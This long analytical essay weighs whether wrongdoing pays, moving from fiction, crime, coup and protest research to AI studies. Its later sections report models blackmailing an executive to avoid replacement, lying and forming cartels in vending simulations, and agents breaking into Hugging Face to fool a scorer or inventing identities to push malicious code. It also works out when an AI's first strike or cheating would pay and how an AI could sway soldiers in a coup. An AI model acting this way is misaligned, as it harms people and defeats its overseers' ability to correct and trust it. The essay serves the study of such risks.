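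Frank Underwood, in the television series *House of Cards*, gains much more from crime. He is the majority whip in the House of Representatives, the official who counts his party's votes and keeps its members in line. When a new president passes him over for secretary of state, he lies and manipulates his way to the vice-presidency and then forces the president out. He personally murders two people who could expose him. By the end of the second season he is president without having won a national election, though he eventually resigns over his crimes.

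Warwick Collins's novel *Computer One* (1993) is about an international computer network that kills for its own safety. The network runs industry, transport and the climate. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Computer One*, a biology professor called Yakuda tells a conference that the network counts as a species because it can reproduce itself. He thinks a sudden rise in radioactivity means that it is getting rid of its main rival, humanity. Publishers Weekly's *Computer One* (1997) describes the conflict in his theory as a struggle over humanity's ecological niche. The network tries to burn him to death with the mirrors of a solar power station, then exterminates people, animals and plants until he and a group of rebels disable it with a virus.

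In Warwick Collins's novel *Computer One*, a network attacks people because it expects them to become a threat. *'Computer One' by Warwick Collins* (2024), a review on a personal blog, praises how hard this makes it to tell aggression from self-defence. As in Saklakov's model, the case for striking first depends on how likely people are to switch the network off. If that chance is 60%, attacking makes sense when the chance of success is above 40%, so an agent in this position can have a good reason to start a war it will probably lose.

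But attacking can also create the danger. Before the network turned on people, most depended on it for everything, and those who distrusted it had moved away. Yakuda's team has to find a way to destroy it because it is exterminating everyone. His biological argument is also weak. Natural selection needs a population of competitors that differ from one another, and a single worldwide network has no competitors of its own kind. The network might still have a practical reason to fear people, but being able to reproduce wouldn't by itself give it one.

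### The author decides who wins

Collins could just as easily have let the network win. Comparing Shakespeare's Macbeth with the real one shows how much an author's choice matters. The real Macbeth's troops killed Duncan in battle in 1040, after Duncan had led an army into Macbeth's territory. Macbeth then ruled for 17 mostly peaceful years and went on a pilgrimage to Rome. No writer close to his time called him a tyrant. A later chronicler added Banquo and the witches to strengthen the Stuart family's claim to the Scottish throne, and Shakespeare was writing for a Stuart king. Even so, Duncan's son eventually defeated and killed the real Macbeth, so both the history and the play give some support to Hobbes's argument about rebels.

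The same scheme fails in one version of *House of Cards* and succeeds in another. In Michael Dobbs's original 1989 novel, a British chief whip called Francis Urquhart nearly becomes prime minister by leaking secrets, faking a financial scandal and blackmailing rivals. A journalist works out what he has done and confronts him on a roof, and he jumps to his death. In the BBC's 1990 version he throws her off instead, which allowed the story to continue, and Dobbs revised the novel to match. In the American version, Netflix cut ties with the lead actor in 2017, and the final season revealed that his character, Frank Underwood, had been poisoned by his closest aide.

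Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, warns against treating stories like these as historical cases. Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, define the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for writing fiction.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that stories can't express uncertainty. An author can't write that the hero is carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. He has to choose one, and every such choice makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a story has ten independent details, each with a 50% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is less than one in a thousand.

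Authors also choose plots that are fun to watch. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, although this may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots. So films probably make hostile machines look easier to notice and defeat than they would be. But an AI that did people's accounts honestly for 50 years would be even less fun to watch, so we can't correct for the bias just by assuming that real AIs would be more dangerous than fictional ones.

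Yudkowsky thinks people treat a film less as a prophecy than as something that happened on another planet, and he admits to having done this himself. Someone cited a rather weak character from a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was making excuses for a fictional character. He allows that an author's choice can be slight evidence of what the author expects. On that basis, *Computer One* is slight evidence of what Collins thought in 1993, but not of how often first strikes succeed.

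### What a story can add

A story can still show its readers a method they hadn't thought of. In Tom Clancy's 1994 novel *Debt of Honor*, a pilot crashes an airliner into the US Capitol and kills the president and most of Congress. The method needed only an airliner and a pilot willing to die, and both existed. A reader responsible for air defence could have asked what would stop such an attack, though the novel was no evidence that one was likely. Seven years after the novel came out, hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon.

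To learn from a fictional crime, we have to check whether each step would work without the author's help. Urquhart's blackmail passes this test fairly well, because a chief whip learns his colleagues' secrets and a blackmail victim has a strong reason not to report it. An AI that handled politicians' private messages would be in a similar position to the chief whip. Underwood's murders do less well, because a real politician who killed a journalist couldn't rely on detectives missing evidence to suit the plot.

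Yudkowsky thinks borrowed stories are more likely to have the opposite effect and stop people from using their own imagination. Someone who begins by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped asking why that possibility deserves more attention than countless others. He is probably right about stories that everybody knows, because a familiar story doesn't teach people a new method, and most people who mention *The Terminator* already know about robot armies.

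### Winners, losers and undetected crimes

Real careers are better evidence than invented ones, but the ones we hear about aren't a random sample. Suppose 1,000 ambitious men each have a 2% chance of seizing a kingdom. About 20 succeed, and historians describe how bold and ruthless they were. Hardly anyone writes about the other 980, who may have been just as bold and ruthless. Statisticians call this survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the cases that lasted long enough to attract attention.

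Stalin, Clive and Cortés were all winners of this kind. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that Cortés surprised on the Mexican coast, landed in Florida in 1528 to conquer it and marched inland with about 300 men. Only four of them, not including Narváez, are known to have survived. His weapons and soldiers were much like those of Cortés. Kokotajlo's argument that three astonishing conquests are too many to explain by luck therefore depends partly on how many expeditions failed as Narváez's did.

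With crime, the bias is often in the opposite direction. Crime looks less effective than it is because we mostly learn about the criminals who fail. A successful fraudster looks like an honest person who got rich. Until December 2008, Bernard Madoff was a respected investment manager, and someone might have cited him as evidence that honesty leads to success. His fraud was exposed when his clients tried to withdraw more money than he had.

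*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates that only about a third of corporate fraud normally comes to light. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in the wake of the Enron scandal, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. The economists compared the fraud that emerged at these companies with the fraud that emerged elsewhere. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. But if it is even roughly right, a study of convicted executives leaves out most of the people who committed fraud, including nearly all of those for whom it worked.

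People with high IQs have fewer convictions on average, but this may not show that they are more peaceful, perhaps because clever criminals are just better at avoiding the police. The psychologists Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva (1988) tested this explanation in *IQ and Delinquency* by asking teenagers in Dunedin, New Zealand, about their offences in confidence and comparing the answers with police records. Delinquents whom the police had missed had IQ scores about as low as those whom the police had caught, and both groups scored lower than teenagers who had committed few or no offences.

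That is evidence for the peaceful side, because it suggests that clever teenagers commit fewer crimes. But it doesn't show that they would find crime less effective. Clever teenagers usually have better prospects at school and work, so the study compares people who differ in their lawful options as well as their intelligence. The offences were also those of young teenagers, who have few chances to commit the crimes in which intelligence helps most.

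### Violent and peaceful uprisings

Researchers can avoid picking famous cases by trying to collect every case of one kind. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan did this in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), using 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or win independence for a region. They counted a campaign as successful if its goal was fully achieved within about a year of its peak and the campaign had clearly contributed. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

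Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns succeed more often mainly because more people join them. Someone who wouldn't join an armed group may still join a strike or a boycott. The average nonviolent campaign in their data had about four times as many participants as the average violent one. Soldiers and officials also find it easier to change sides when protesters aren't trying to kill them.

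One objection is that people may turn to violence because peaceful methods have already failed or have no chance. Suppose campaigns succeed 60% of the time against mild governments and 20% of the time against brutal ones, whatever method they use. If most people facing a brutal government take up arms, the results might look like these invented figures.

| | Nonviolent campaigns | Number that succeed | Violent campaigns | Number that succeed |
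| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild government | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Brutal government | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 52 | 100 | 28 |

The totals are close to what Chenoweth and Stephan found, even though violence makes no difference in this example. The two researchers knew about this problem and adjusted statistically for factors such as how democratic and how powerful each government was, and nonviolent campaigns still did better. But a movement's leaders choose their methods using knowledge about their opponents that no dataset includes.

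The list also includes only campaigns that attracted at least 1,000 people, so it leaves out peaceful movements that the police crushed in the first week and tiny armed groups that failed. The two kinds of campaign are also hard to separate. *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (Kadivar and Ketchley, 2018) points out that many uprisings usually described as nonviolent involved rioters who threw stones or attacked police stations. Rioting may therefore explain some of the success that researchers credit to peaceful protest.

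Both nonviolent and violent revolutions have become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that since 2010 fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded, and only 8% of violent ones. Chenoweth thinks governments have become better at dividing and discrediting protesters, while movements have become smaller and have relied too much on street demonstrations. These are easier to organise online than strikes but put less pressure on a government. Nonviolence still succeeds more often, but a method that worked in 60% of cases in one decade may do much worse once opponents have studied it. The same should apply to an AI's preferred methods, peaceful or not, if its opponents have time to learn from them.

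These figures also don't directly compare villainy with lawful action. A banned strike is nonviolent but illegal, and few people would call armed revolt against a murderous dictator villainy. The reason nonviolence works matters more for AI. Rebels do better if they attract crowds and win over soldiers, so they have a practical reason not to frighten people. An AI with enough copies of itself wouldn't need the crowds, and peaceful resistance would lose much of its advantage against a ruler whose soldiers were obedient machines.

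### Terrorism and concessions

Terrorism is easier to classify as villainy, since it means attacking civilians to get something from a third party, usually a government. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms looked at 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations. He identified 42 policy goals that the groups had announced, such as expelling foreign troops, and judged that they had achieved three, or 7%. The groups that achieved those three attacked military targets more often than civilian ones.

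Abrahms's explanation is that people who suffer an attack on civilians assume the attackers want to destroy their whole society, so they see no point in making concessions, even when the attackers have asked only for something limited. Machiavelli's ruler who never puts away the knife has the same problem.

But whether 7% is a low success rate depends on what the groups could have achieved by other means, and Abrahms had no set of peaceful groups with the same goals to compare them with. Al-Qaeda, for example, wasn't going to achieve its goals through elections. His list also underrepresents successful groups, because a group that has won usually stops fighting and wouldn't appear on a list of current threats. The Irgun, a Jewish group that bombed British targets in Palestine in the 1940s, had disbanded long before Abrahms's list, and its leader had become prime minister of Israel. Historians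 disagree about how much the bombings contributed to Britain's decision to leave.

Later researchers have compared groups fighting in civil wars, which is fairer because all of them have already chosen violence. Jakana Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, studied African civil wars between 1989 and 2010 and found that governments were more likely to negotiate with rebels, and to make concessions to them, when the rebels had carried out more terrorist attacks. However, Virginia Page Fortna (2015) found in *Do Terrorists Win?* that rebels who used terrorism were less likely to win outright than other rebels, although their wars tended to last longer.

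Both could be right. A government under attack may offer talks or a few ministries to stop the bombing without ever handing over the country, so terrorism could be a workable way to win concessions even if it is a poor way to win outright. Thomas's result could also arise partly because rebels attack more when they sense that the government is already about to give in. Fortna's could arise because rebels turn to terrorism when they are losing, though she tried to allow for this and doubted that it explained the result.

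It is hard to learn much about a superintelligence from either study. The rebels used terrorism because they were weaker than the government, and their bombs were partly a way to get attention. An AI might have better ways to put pressure on a government, such as threatening to switch off a bank's computers, and it could state its demands exactly. But Abrahms's problem would be severe for it, because people already suspect a hostile AI would want to kill everyone, and they would have little reason to believe that one concession would satisfy it.

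### Coups and their aftermath

Coups have succeeded much more often than terrorism. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts, of which 227, almost half, succeeded. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the country's leader, and counts it as a success if they held power for at least seven days.

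The list counts only open attempts, so it leaves out many failures. If the secret police arrest the plotters before anyone leaves the barracks, there is no attempt to count. If one plot collapsed in this way for every attempt on the list, the success rate for plots would be about 25%. Few plotters would be satisfied with losing power on the eighth day, but the list counts that as a success because they held it for a week.

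People who attempt coups also choose when to act, and most officers in most years don't try. So a 50% success rate doesn't mean that a typical officer would have an even chance if he tried tomorrow. It is closer to the success rate of a criminal who waits for good opportunities, although many plotters can't wait because they expect to be arrested.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) suggests why some military coups succeed and others fail. Coups led by generals succeed much more often than those led by junior officers. Singh thinks this is less because of how many troops generals command than because they can make everyone else expect them to win. Most soldiers don't want to die in a civil war, so they join whichever side seems likely to win. Plotters who capture the radio station and announce that they have already won can make it true, because soldiers who believe the announcement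 stop resisting.

This matters more for a very capable AI than the overall success rate does. An AI that carried an army's messages could influence what each soldier thought the others were doing better than any general could. It could start with a lie and no troops. But officers who suspected the AI could check what they heard in other ways, and Singh's book gives rulers a reason not to let one system control every channel.

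A coup also has to be judged by what happens afterwards. *Introducing Archigos*, by Hein Goemans, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza (2009), describes a dataset of national leaders from 1875 to 2004 that records how each leader gained and lost office and what happened to them in the next year. Most leaders removed by force ended up in exile, in prison or dead, while the great majority of those who left according to the rules avoided all three.

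As a rough example, suppose half of all coups succeed, half of the winners later lose power in another coup, and four in five of those ousted come to a bad end. The second and third figures are invented, but with these numbers only 30% of the original plotters both win and avoid a bad end. A general who could retire on a pension should probably not take those odds unless he wants power very badly.

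But Goemans and his colleagues' figures sort leaders by how they left office, so they don't quite compare villains with honest politicians. Some elected presidents lose power in coups, and some murderous leaders die of natural causes. Honest politicians are also in danger in countries where soldiers shoot former presidents. The lawful route there may be worth so little that a coup is the better choice despite the risks.

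Fear of the consequences can also make leaders more violent. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans argued that some governments fighting the First World War had reason to keep going even when they expected to lose. Their leaders thought a small defeat would ruin them at home as surely as a big one, so they gambled on a victory that might save them. Similarly, threatening to delete an AI for its first crime would leave little to deter it from a second.

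### Selfish people in politics and business

Most people who want power try to rise within an institution, as Underwood did, rather than plan a coup, and psychologists have studied whether selfishness helps them. Scientific American's *Which Leads to Greater Political Power* describes how Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues studied this in the US Senate. They used 502 videos of speeches by all 151 senators who served between 1989 and 1998, choosing one at random for each senator in each two-year Congress. Trained observers watched the first minute of each speech for signs of virtue, such as modesty, gratitude and remarks about compromise, and signs of vice, such as a lack of emotion, an overly expansive posture and frequent use of the word "I".

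The researchers measured influence by how many colleagues cosponsored a senator's bills, which correlated with how many of those bills became law. Senators who looked more virtuous got more cosponsors. Most signs of vice made little difference, but senators who showed signs of psychopathy got fewer cosponsors.

Scientific American takes this as some evidence that Machiavellian politicians may be less effective. That seems too strong, since psychopathy was the only vice studied that went with less influence. A minute of a public speech is also a poor test of virtue, so the result may show only that it helps to seem kind. Underwood is charming in public and reveals his real opinions in asides to the viewer, and the perfectly unjust man in Plato's *Republic*, who appears just, would have been rated as highly virtuous.

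Everyone in the study had already won a seat in the Senate. If ruthlessness helps people get elected but makes them worse colleagues, a study of senators alone would produce this same result but would not show that ruthlessness had helped them win. Colleagues also cosponsor bills by choice, so the number of cosponsors measures the kind of influence that depends most on their goodwill. It wouldn't capture the influence of a senator who got his way by threatening people in private.

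In *People with Disagreeable Personalities Do Not Have an Advantage in Pursuing Power at Work* (2020), Cameron Anderson and colleagues avoided studying only people who had already succeeded. They had personality tests that several hundred American students took before starting their careers, and found out about 14 years later how much power each had at work. "Disagreeable" meant selfish, combative and manipulative. In one of their two studies, they also asked co-workers how much power each person had, so they didn't have to rely on self-ratings alone.

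Disagreeable students ended up with no more or less power than agreeable ones. This was true for both men and women, and seemed to hold whether or not the organisation had a cutthroat culture. Sociable, energetic students did gain more power, so the method could detect an advantage when there was one. This study gives better grounds than the Senate study for doubting that selfishness helps, because the researchers measured personality first and power later.

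Still, being disagreeable isn't a crime, and most of the students probably never committed a serious fraud, so we can learn little from the study about the few who might have. The comparison may also be slightly unfair, because people who are unpleasant at 20 may differ from their classmates in other ways that affect their careers. And none of the students was much more capable than everyone they worked with, so we can't tell from the results how a person that capable would fare.

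Disagreeable people did no better and no worse because they were more aggressive and domineering at work, which helped them gain power, but also less generous and cooperative, which held them back by about as much. These traits tend to go together in humans, so it is fairly unusual for someone to bully people when it is useful and be helpful to everyone else. An AI without a human personality might not have this limitation. It could be generous to most people and aggressive toward the few from whom it would gain something, and it could be better than any student at telling them apart.

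## What AI systems do when wrongdoing would serve their goal

Researchers can give an AI the same opportunity for wrongdoing hundreds of times, whereas they can't rerun Cortés's conquest of Mexico to see how often he would win. They usually run these tests on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and often record only whether the model lies, cheats or threatens someone. To learn whether villainy works, we also need to know what the model gained by it and what it could have gained honestly.

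### Blackmail

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of an invented company. In the main version, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was going to replace the model that afternoon with one that had different goals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

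The models chose wrongdoing, but the researchers didn't test whether it worked. They checked only whether the model sent a threat, and Kyle never had to decide how to respond. He might have given in, or he might have switched the model off at once, since a threat from software is a good reason to stop running it.

The researchers accept the usual objection that the models had few alternatives. They deliberately set up a choice between failure and harm, and they put the information about the affair and the replacement so close together that a model could hardly miss the connection. A model that did nothing would be replaced by evening, so it had almost nothing to lose by making a threat. The experiment doesn't show that models would choose blackmail if they had a decent honest option.

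Some of the models blackmailed Kyle even when their replacement would have had the same goals. Having nothing to lose doesn't explain this, because an agent that cared only about those goals would have had no reason to resist being replaced. The models may have valued their own survival, or they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story in which an AI that learns a secret just before its shutdown is bound to use it.

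Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. If models behave better when they suspect a test, experiments like this one make them look safer than they are. But the researchers didn't control what the model believed, and a model absorbed in the story may be more likely both to call it real and to act out its part.

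### A year of selling snacks

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, runs simulations in which dishonesty can affect how much money a model makes. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes one in which a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year, buying stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers who may try to cheat it. The model starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

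Early models were more gullible than dishonest. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small real shop in Anthropic's office, and it lost money partly because customers talked it into discounts. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of just over $8,000 in a business simulation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500, according to Futurism. Some of Opus 4.6's money came from lying. According to Claude World, a website about the Claude models, it got 40% off from one supplier after claiming to buy more than 500 units a month exclusively from him, though it was also buying from his competitors. It also saved hundreds of dollars by not paying refunds to customers who complained.

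Each of these lies was profitable, but a model that lies a lot and earns a lot may just be a good trader that also lies. The best test would be to run the same model with and without lying, and the closest substitute is to compare successive versions. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped most of its predecessors' dishonest habits and earned less than Opus 4.7. Greater honesty may have reduced its earnings, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests another explanation, that the model wrote such long reasoning that it kept filling its memory and forgetting things. It did much better when Andon Labs turned its effort down, though still not as well as Opus 4.7.

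In another version, the Arena, several models run competing machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 there without deceiving anyone, according to Distill Intelligence, an automated news digest. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, returned to the misconduct of earlier models. It invented a lower quote from a rival distributor to push a supplier's price down. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs.

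The most useful comparison comes from July 2026, when Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in the Arena. The models knew that their rivals were AIs but not which ones. TechFeed, a Japanese news digest, gives each model's final balance, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives how many truces each one broke across all the runs.

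| Model | Final balance | Truces broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 |

Of the three models, the one that broke by far the most agreements finished a close second, and the one that kept its agreements most faithfully finished a distant last. Three models are too few to show whether breaking agreements helps or hurts. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives the impression that Opus 5 won, with an average of $11,182, but TechFeed attributes that figure to the version in which a model runs its machine alone, without rivals. The winner, GPT-5.6 Sol, wasn't honest either, since Vending Times reports that it proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

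TechRepublic also reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might break American antitrust law, but later moved toward it anyway. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six simulated years. A real company that did this could expect complaints, lawsuits and perhaps an investigation, some of them years later. The score doesn't count anything that would happen after the year ends, so it makes dishonesty look more profitable than it would be for a business that had to keep operating.

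### Cheating when the game may end

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, and Alloui-Cros, at Oxford, tested whether language models cheat more when cheating becomes more profitable. They had the models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with Axelrod's payoffs, against ten simple programs such as Tit for Tat. They asked each model to score as many points as it could and told it the chance that each round would be the last. Each tournament had five phases. After each phase, high-scoring strategies gained copies in a population of 24, and low-scoring ones lost them.

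The 10%, 25% and 75% chances of the game ending after each round correspond to discount factors of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. With these payoffs, cooperation makes sense only if the discount factor is at least 0.5, so a calculating player should mostly cooperate in the first two cases and cheat in the third. Each model began with two copies.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Final copies of Gemini | Final copies of GPT |
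| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

Gemini used the strategy the theory recommends, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating until it died out. When matches were short, cheating clearly helped Gemini spread. Gemini averaged only slightly more points per move than GPT-4o mini (2.21 versus 2.17), but the researchers' copying rule turned small differences in score into large differences in the number of copies. By the end, the only other survivor was a program that also starts by cheating, so in nearly every match both sides earned about 1 point per move, instead of the 3 that two cooperators would each have earned.

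In another tournament, where most players were language models and matches were long, Gemini cooperated 92.5% of the time and tied with the best of the simple programs. It apparently cheated only when cheating was likely to benefit it, like the selective criminal described in an earlier section.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these conditions only once, with small models that are now outdated. Picking the letter D in a points game also doesn't harm anyone. The result is fairly good evidence that a language model can weigh the future against the present, but weak evidence that it would do so when a real person's savings were at stake.

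### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On every turn, each side announced what it would do and then secretly chose its action, which let Payne count how often the models lied.

Claude kept its word 84% of the time while the stakes were low. Once it was considering nuclear action, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced, and its opponents never adjusted. When there was no deadline, Claude won all six of its games against the other models. GPT-5.2 was mostly honest and restrained in its four games without a deadline, and lost them all.

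This reversed in games with a deadline, where GPT-5.2 won six of its eight and Claude won two of its six. GPT-5.2 would build a reputation for backing down, then escalate suddenly near the end. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12, took GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness, and lost. A known last round also undermines honesty in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Gemini's announcements matched its actions only half the time, and it won four of its 12 games against the other models, fewer than either rival. This suggests that a player who is usually reliable gains more from a lie than one nobody believes. But the models also differed in other ways. GPT-5.2 lost its open-ended games mainly because it wouldn't escalate, and lying about that might not have helped.

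Threats worked badly, with opponents de-escalating after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level threats or attacks. But the opponents were unusually stubborn. The game offered eight ways to concede or surrender, and no model used any of them in any game, even when losing. A human government facing the same threats might give way more often.

The game also rewarded aggression more than the real world would. Every crisis had a winner, even those that ended in all-out nuclear war, whereas a real leader would have to consider how much of the country would survive. Payne had also told the models what kind of leader they were playing, one of them an unpredictable risk-taker, so some of their ruthlessness may have come from playing the role they were given.

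### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skill, in which an agent proves that it has broken into a practice target by retrieving a hidden piece of text. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from two nonprofits that study AI risk, found that about 1,200 agents contacted one another and that about 700 of those joined the attack.

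Many of these agents couldn't do their tasks as intended, because the weakness they were supposed to use couldn't lead to the hidden text. Within hours they worked out the text by another method. But they had read a paper about the test and believed an automated scorer would check how they got it and disqualify them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it, not to steal answers.

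The agents never found out how to fool it, and they didn't need to, because OpenAI hadn't included the check they were worried about. Any of them could have passed days earlier by handing in the text it already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents didn't improve their scores. METR adds that many of them, including the main organisers, abruptly stopped running on 12 July for reasons it couldn't establish, so we don't know what they would have managed with more time.

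The attack therefore failed, but honesty would have done no better, because an honest agent with an impossible task would have scored nothing. A small, quiet cheat would have earned full marks. The agents chose a huge, conspicuous one instead because they had misjudged how they would be scored.

Some agents appealed to one another's self-interest. Finding out about the scorer sometimes meant ruining one's own attempt at the test, so organisers looked for agents that were running out of time. One recruiter told an agent that it had already disqualified itself by seeing the answer, so it had no score left to lose. Several agents did ruin their own attempts to help the group. METR attributes this partly to a general inclination to help other agents, which in this case served the group's wrongdoing.

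Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, or even unethical. One held back until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, then treated this as permission. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. So copies of the same model don't always make the same choice, which somewhat supports Kelly's view that a plot becomes harder as it needs more helpers. But of 533 agents active shortly before the attack, more than 90% joined it, and those that refused didn't stop it.

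Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI's own security alerts led it to the agents on 19 July, after they had also broken into some of its internal systems. The programmer Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier clues, and OpenAI says that one of its teams had seen an agent using forbidden channels in late May.

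OpenAI then locked away the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of its newest models. It is now training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. This would be a very bad outcome for an AI that wanted to keep running or pass its goals on to a successor. But METR's account gives little sign that these agents were thinking about anything beyond the test, so they may not have considered these consequences as a reason not to attack.

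### False names and a malicious update

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at a hacking challenge by seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In ten attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which made 43 of the 122 attempts, and the other involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

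In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the people who ran the project, invented several identities, and used them to pressure one of those people to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look innocent and considered starting again under another name. A human reviewer refused the code. AISI says the most serious attempts all failed and it has found no resulting harm, though in several cases only an alert person prevented harm.

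The agents were trying to solve the challenge, as the institute had asked. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task, much the same position as that of the models that blackmailed Kyle. But AISI says this doesn't fully explain what happened, because in other attempts the agent had everything it needed to succeed in the intended way. Those attempts are stronger evidence against the view that clever agents prefer lawful means, because the agent turned to deception when the intended solution was available, although it may have underrated that solution or failed to see it.

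The institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. Within about an hour, they had stopped every run, and they also cut off internal access to the most capable models. So these agents lost their chance to finish the challenge.

### Calculation, habit and acting

An agent may act ruthlessly because training has rewarded that behaviour often enough, without having worked out that it would serve its goal. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their surroundings during one training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. A model with that history may look for a way to cheat out of habit whenever it gets stuck.

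The rewards in such a test can make cheating the better choice even when it seldom works. Suppose a pass earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. An agent that thinks its task is impossible gets 0 by stopping, so if a failed attempt carries no penalty, any chance of cheating successfully is worth taking. If the graders instead gave 0.6 points for correctly reporting that a task was broken, cheating would need a better than 60% chance of success. If they also took away a point for a failed cheat, it would need a better than 80% chance. OpenAI's plan to reward agents for stopping safely works in the same way, by giving them credit for a legitimate alternative to cheating. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident.

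Models were also more than 100 times less likely to attack the computers around them when OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The simplest explanation is that models pick up from their surroundings what sort of behaviour fits, and breaking in fits a test that is entirely about breaking into computers. An agent with a fixed hostile plan might also behave well in the ChatGPT setup if it thought somebody was more likely to be watching. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

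It is also unclear how far the agents believed that real people would be harmed, and AISI describes the evidence as mixed. If Mythos 5 thought the project's reviewers were part of the exercise, it was playing a hacker rather than choosing to deceive strangers. The code would have been just as harmful if the reviewers had accepted it, so the agent's beliefs hardly matter for predicting damage. But they matter a great deal for predicting what it would do if it knew the reviewers were real.

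Of all these studies, the repeated prisoner's dilemmas come closest to separating calculation from habit, because the researchers changed the value of cheating and kept the rest of the game the same. Gemini's behaviour changed in response, but GPT-4o mini's didn't. In a single tournament, a model that cheats by calculation may look identical to one that always cheats. A similar test of blackmail would give the model an honest way to keep its job and vary how likely it was to work. If the model blackmailed Kyle just as often when a polite request was likely to succeed, it would be following a habit or a script, and we would learn little about whether blackmail is effective.

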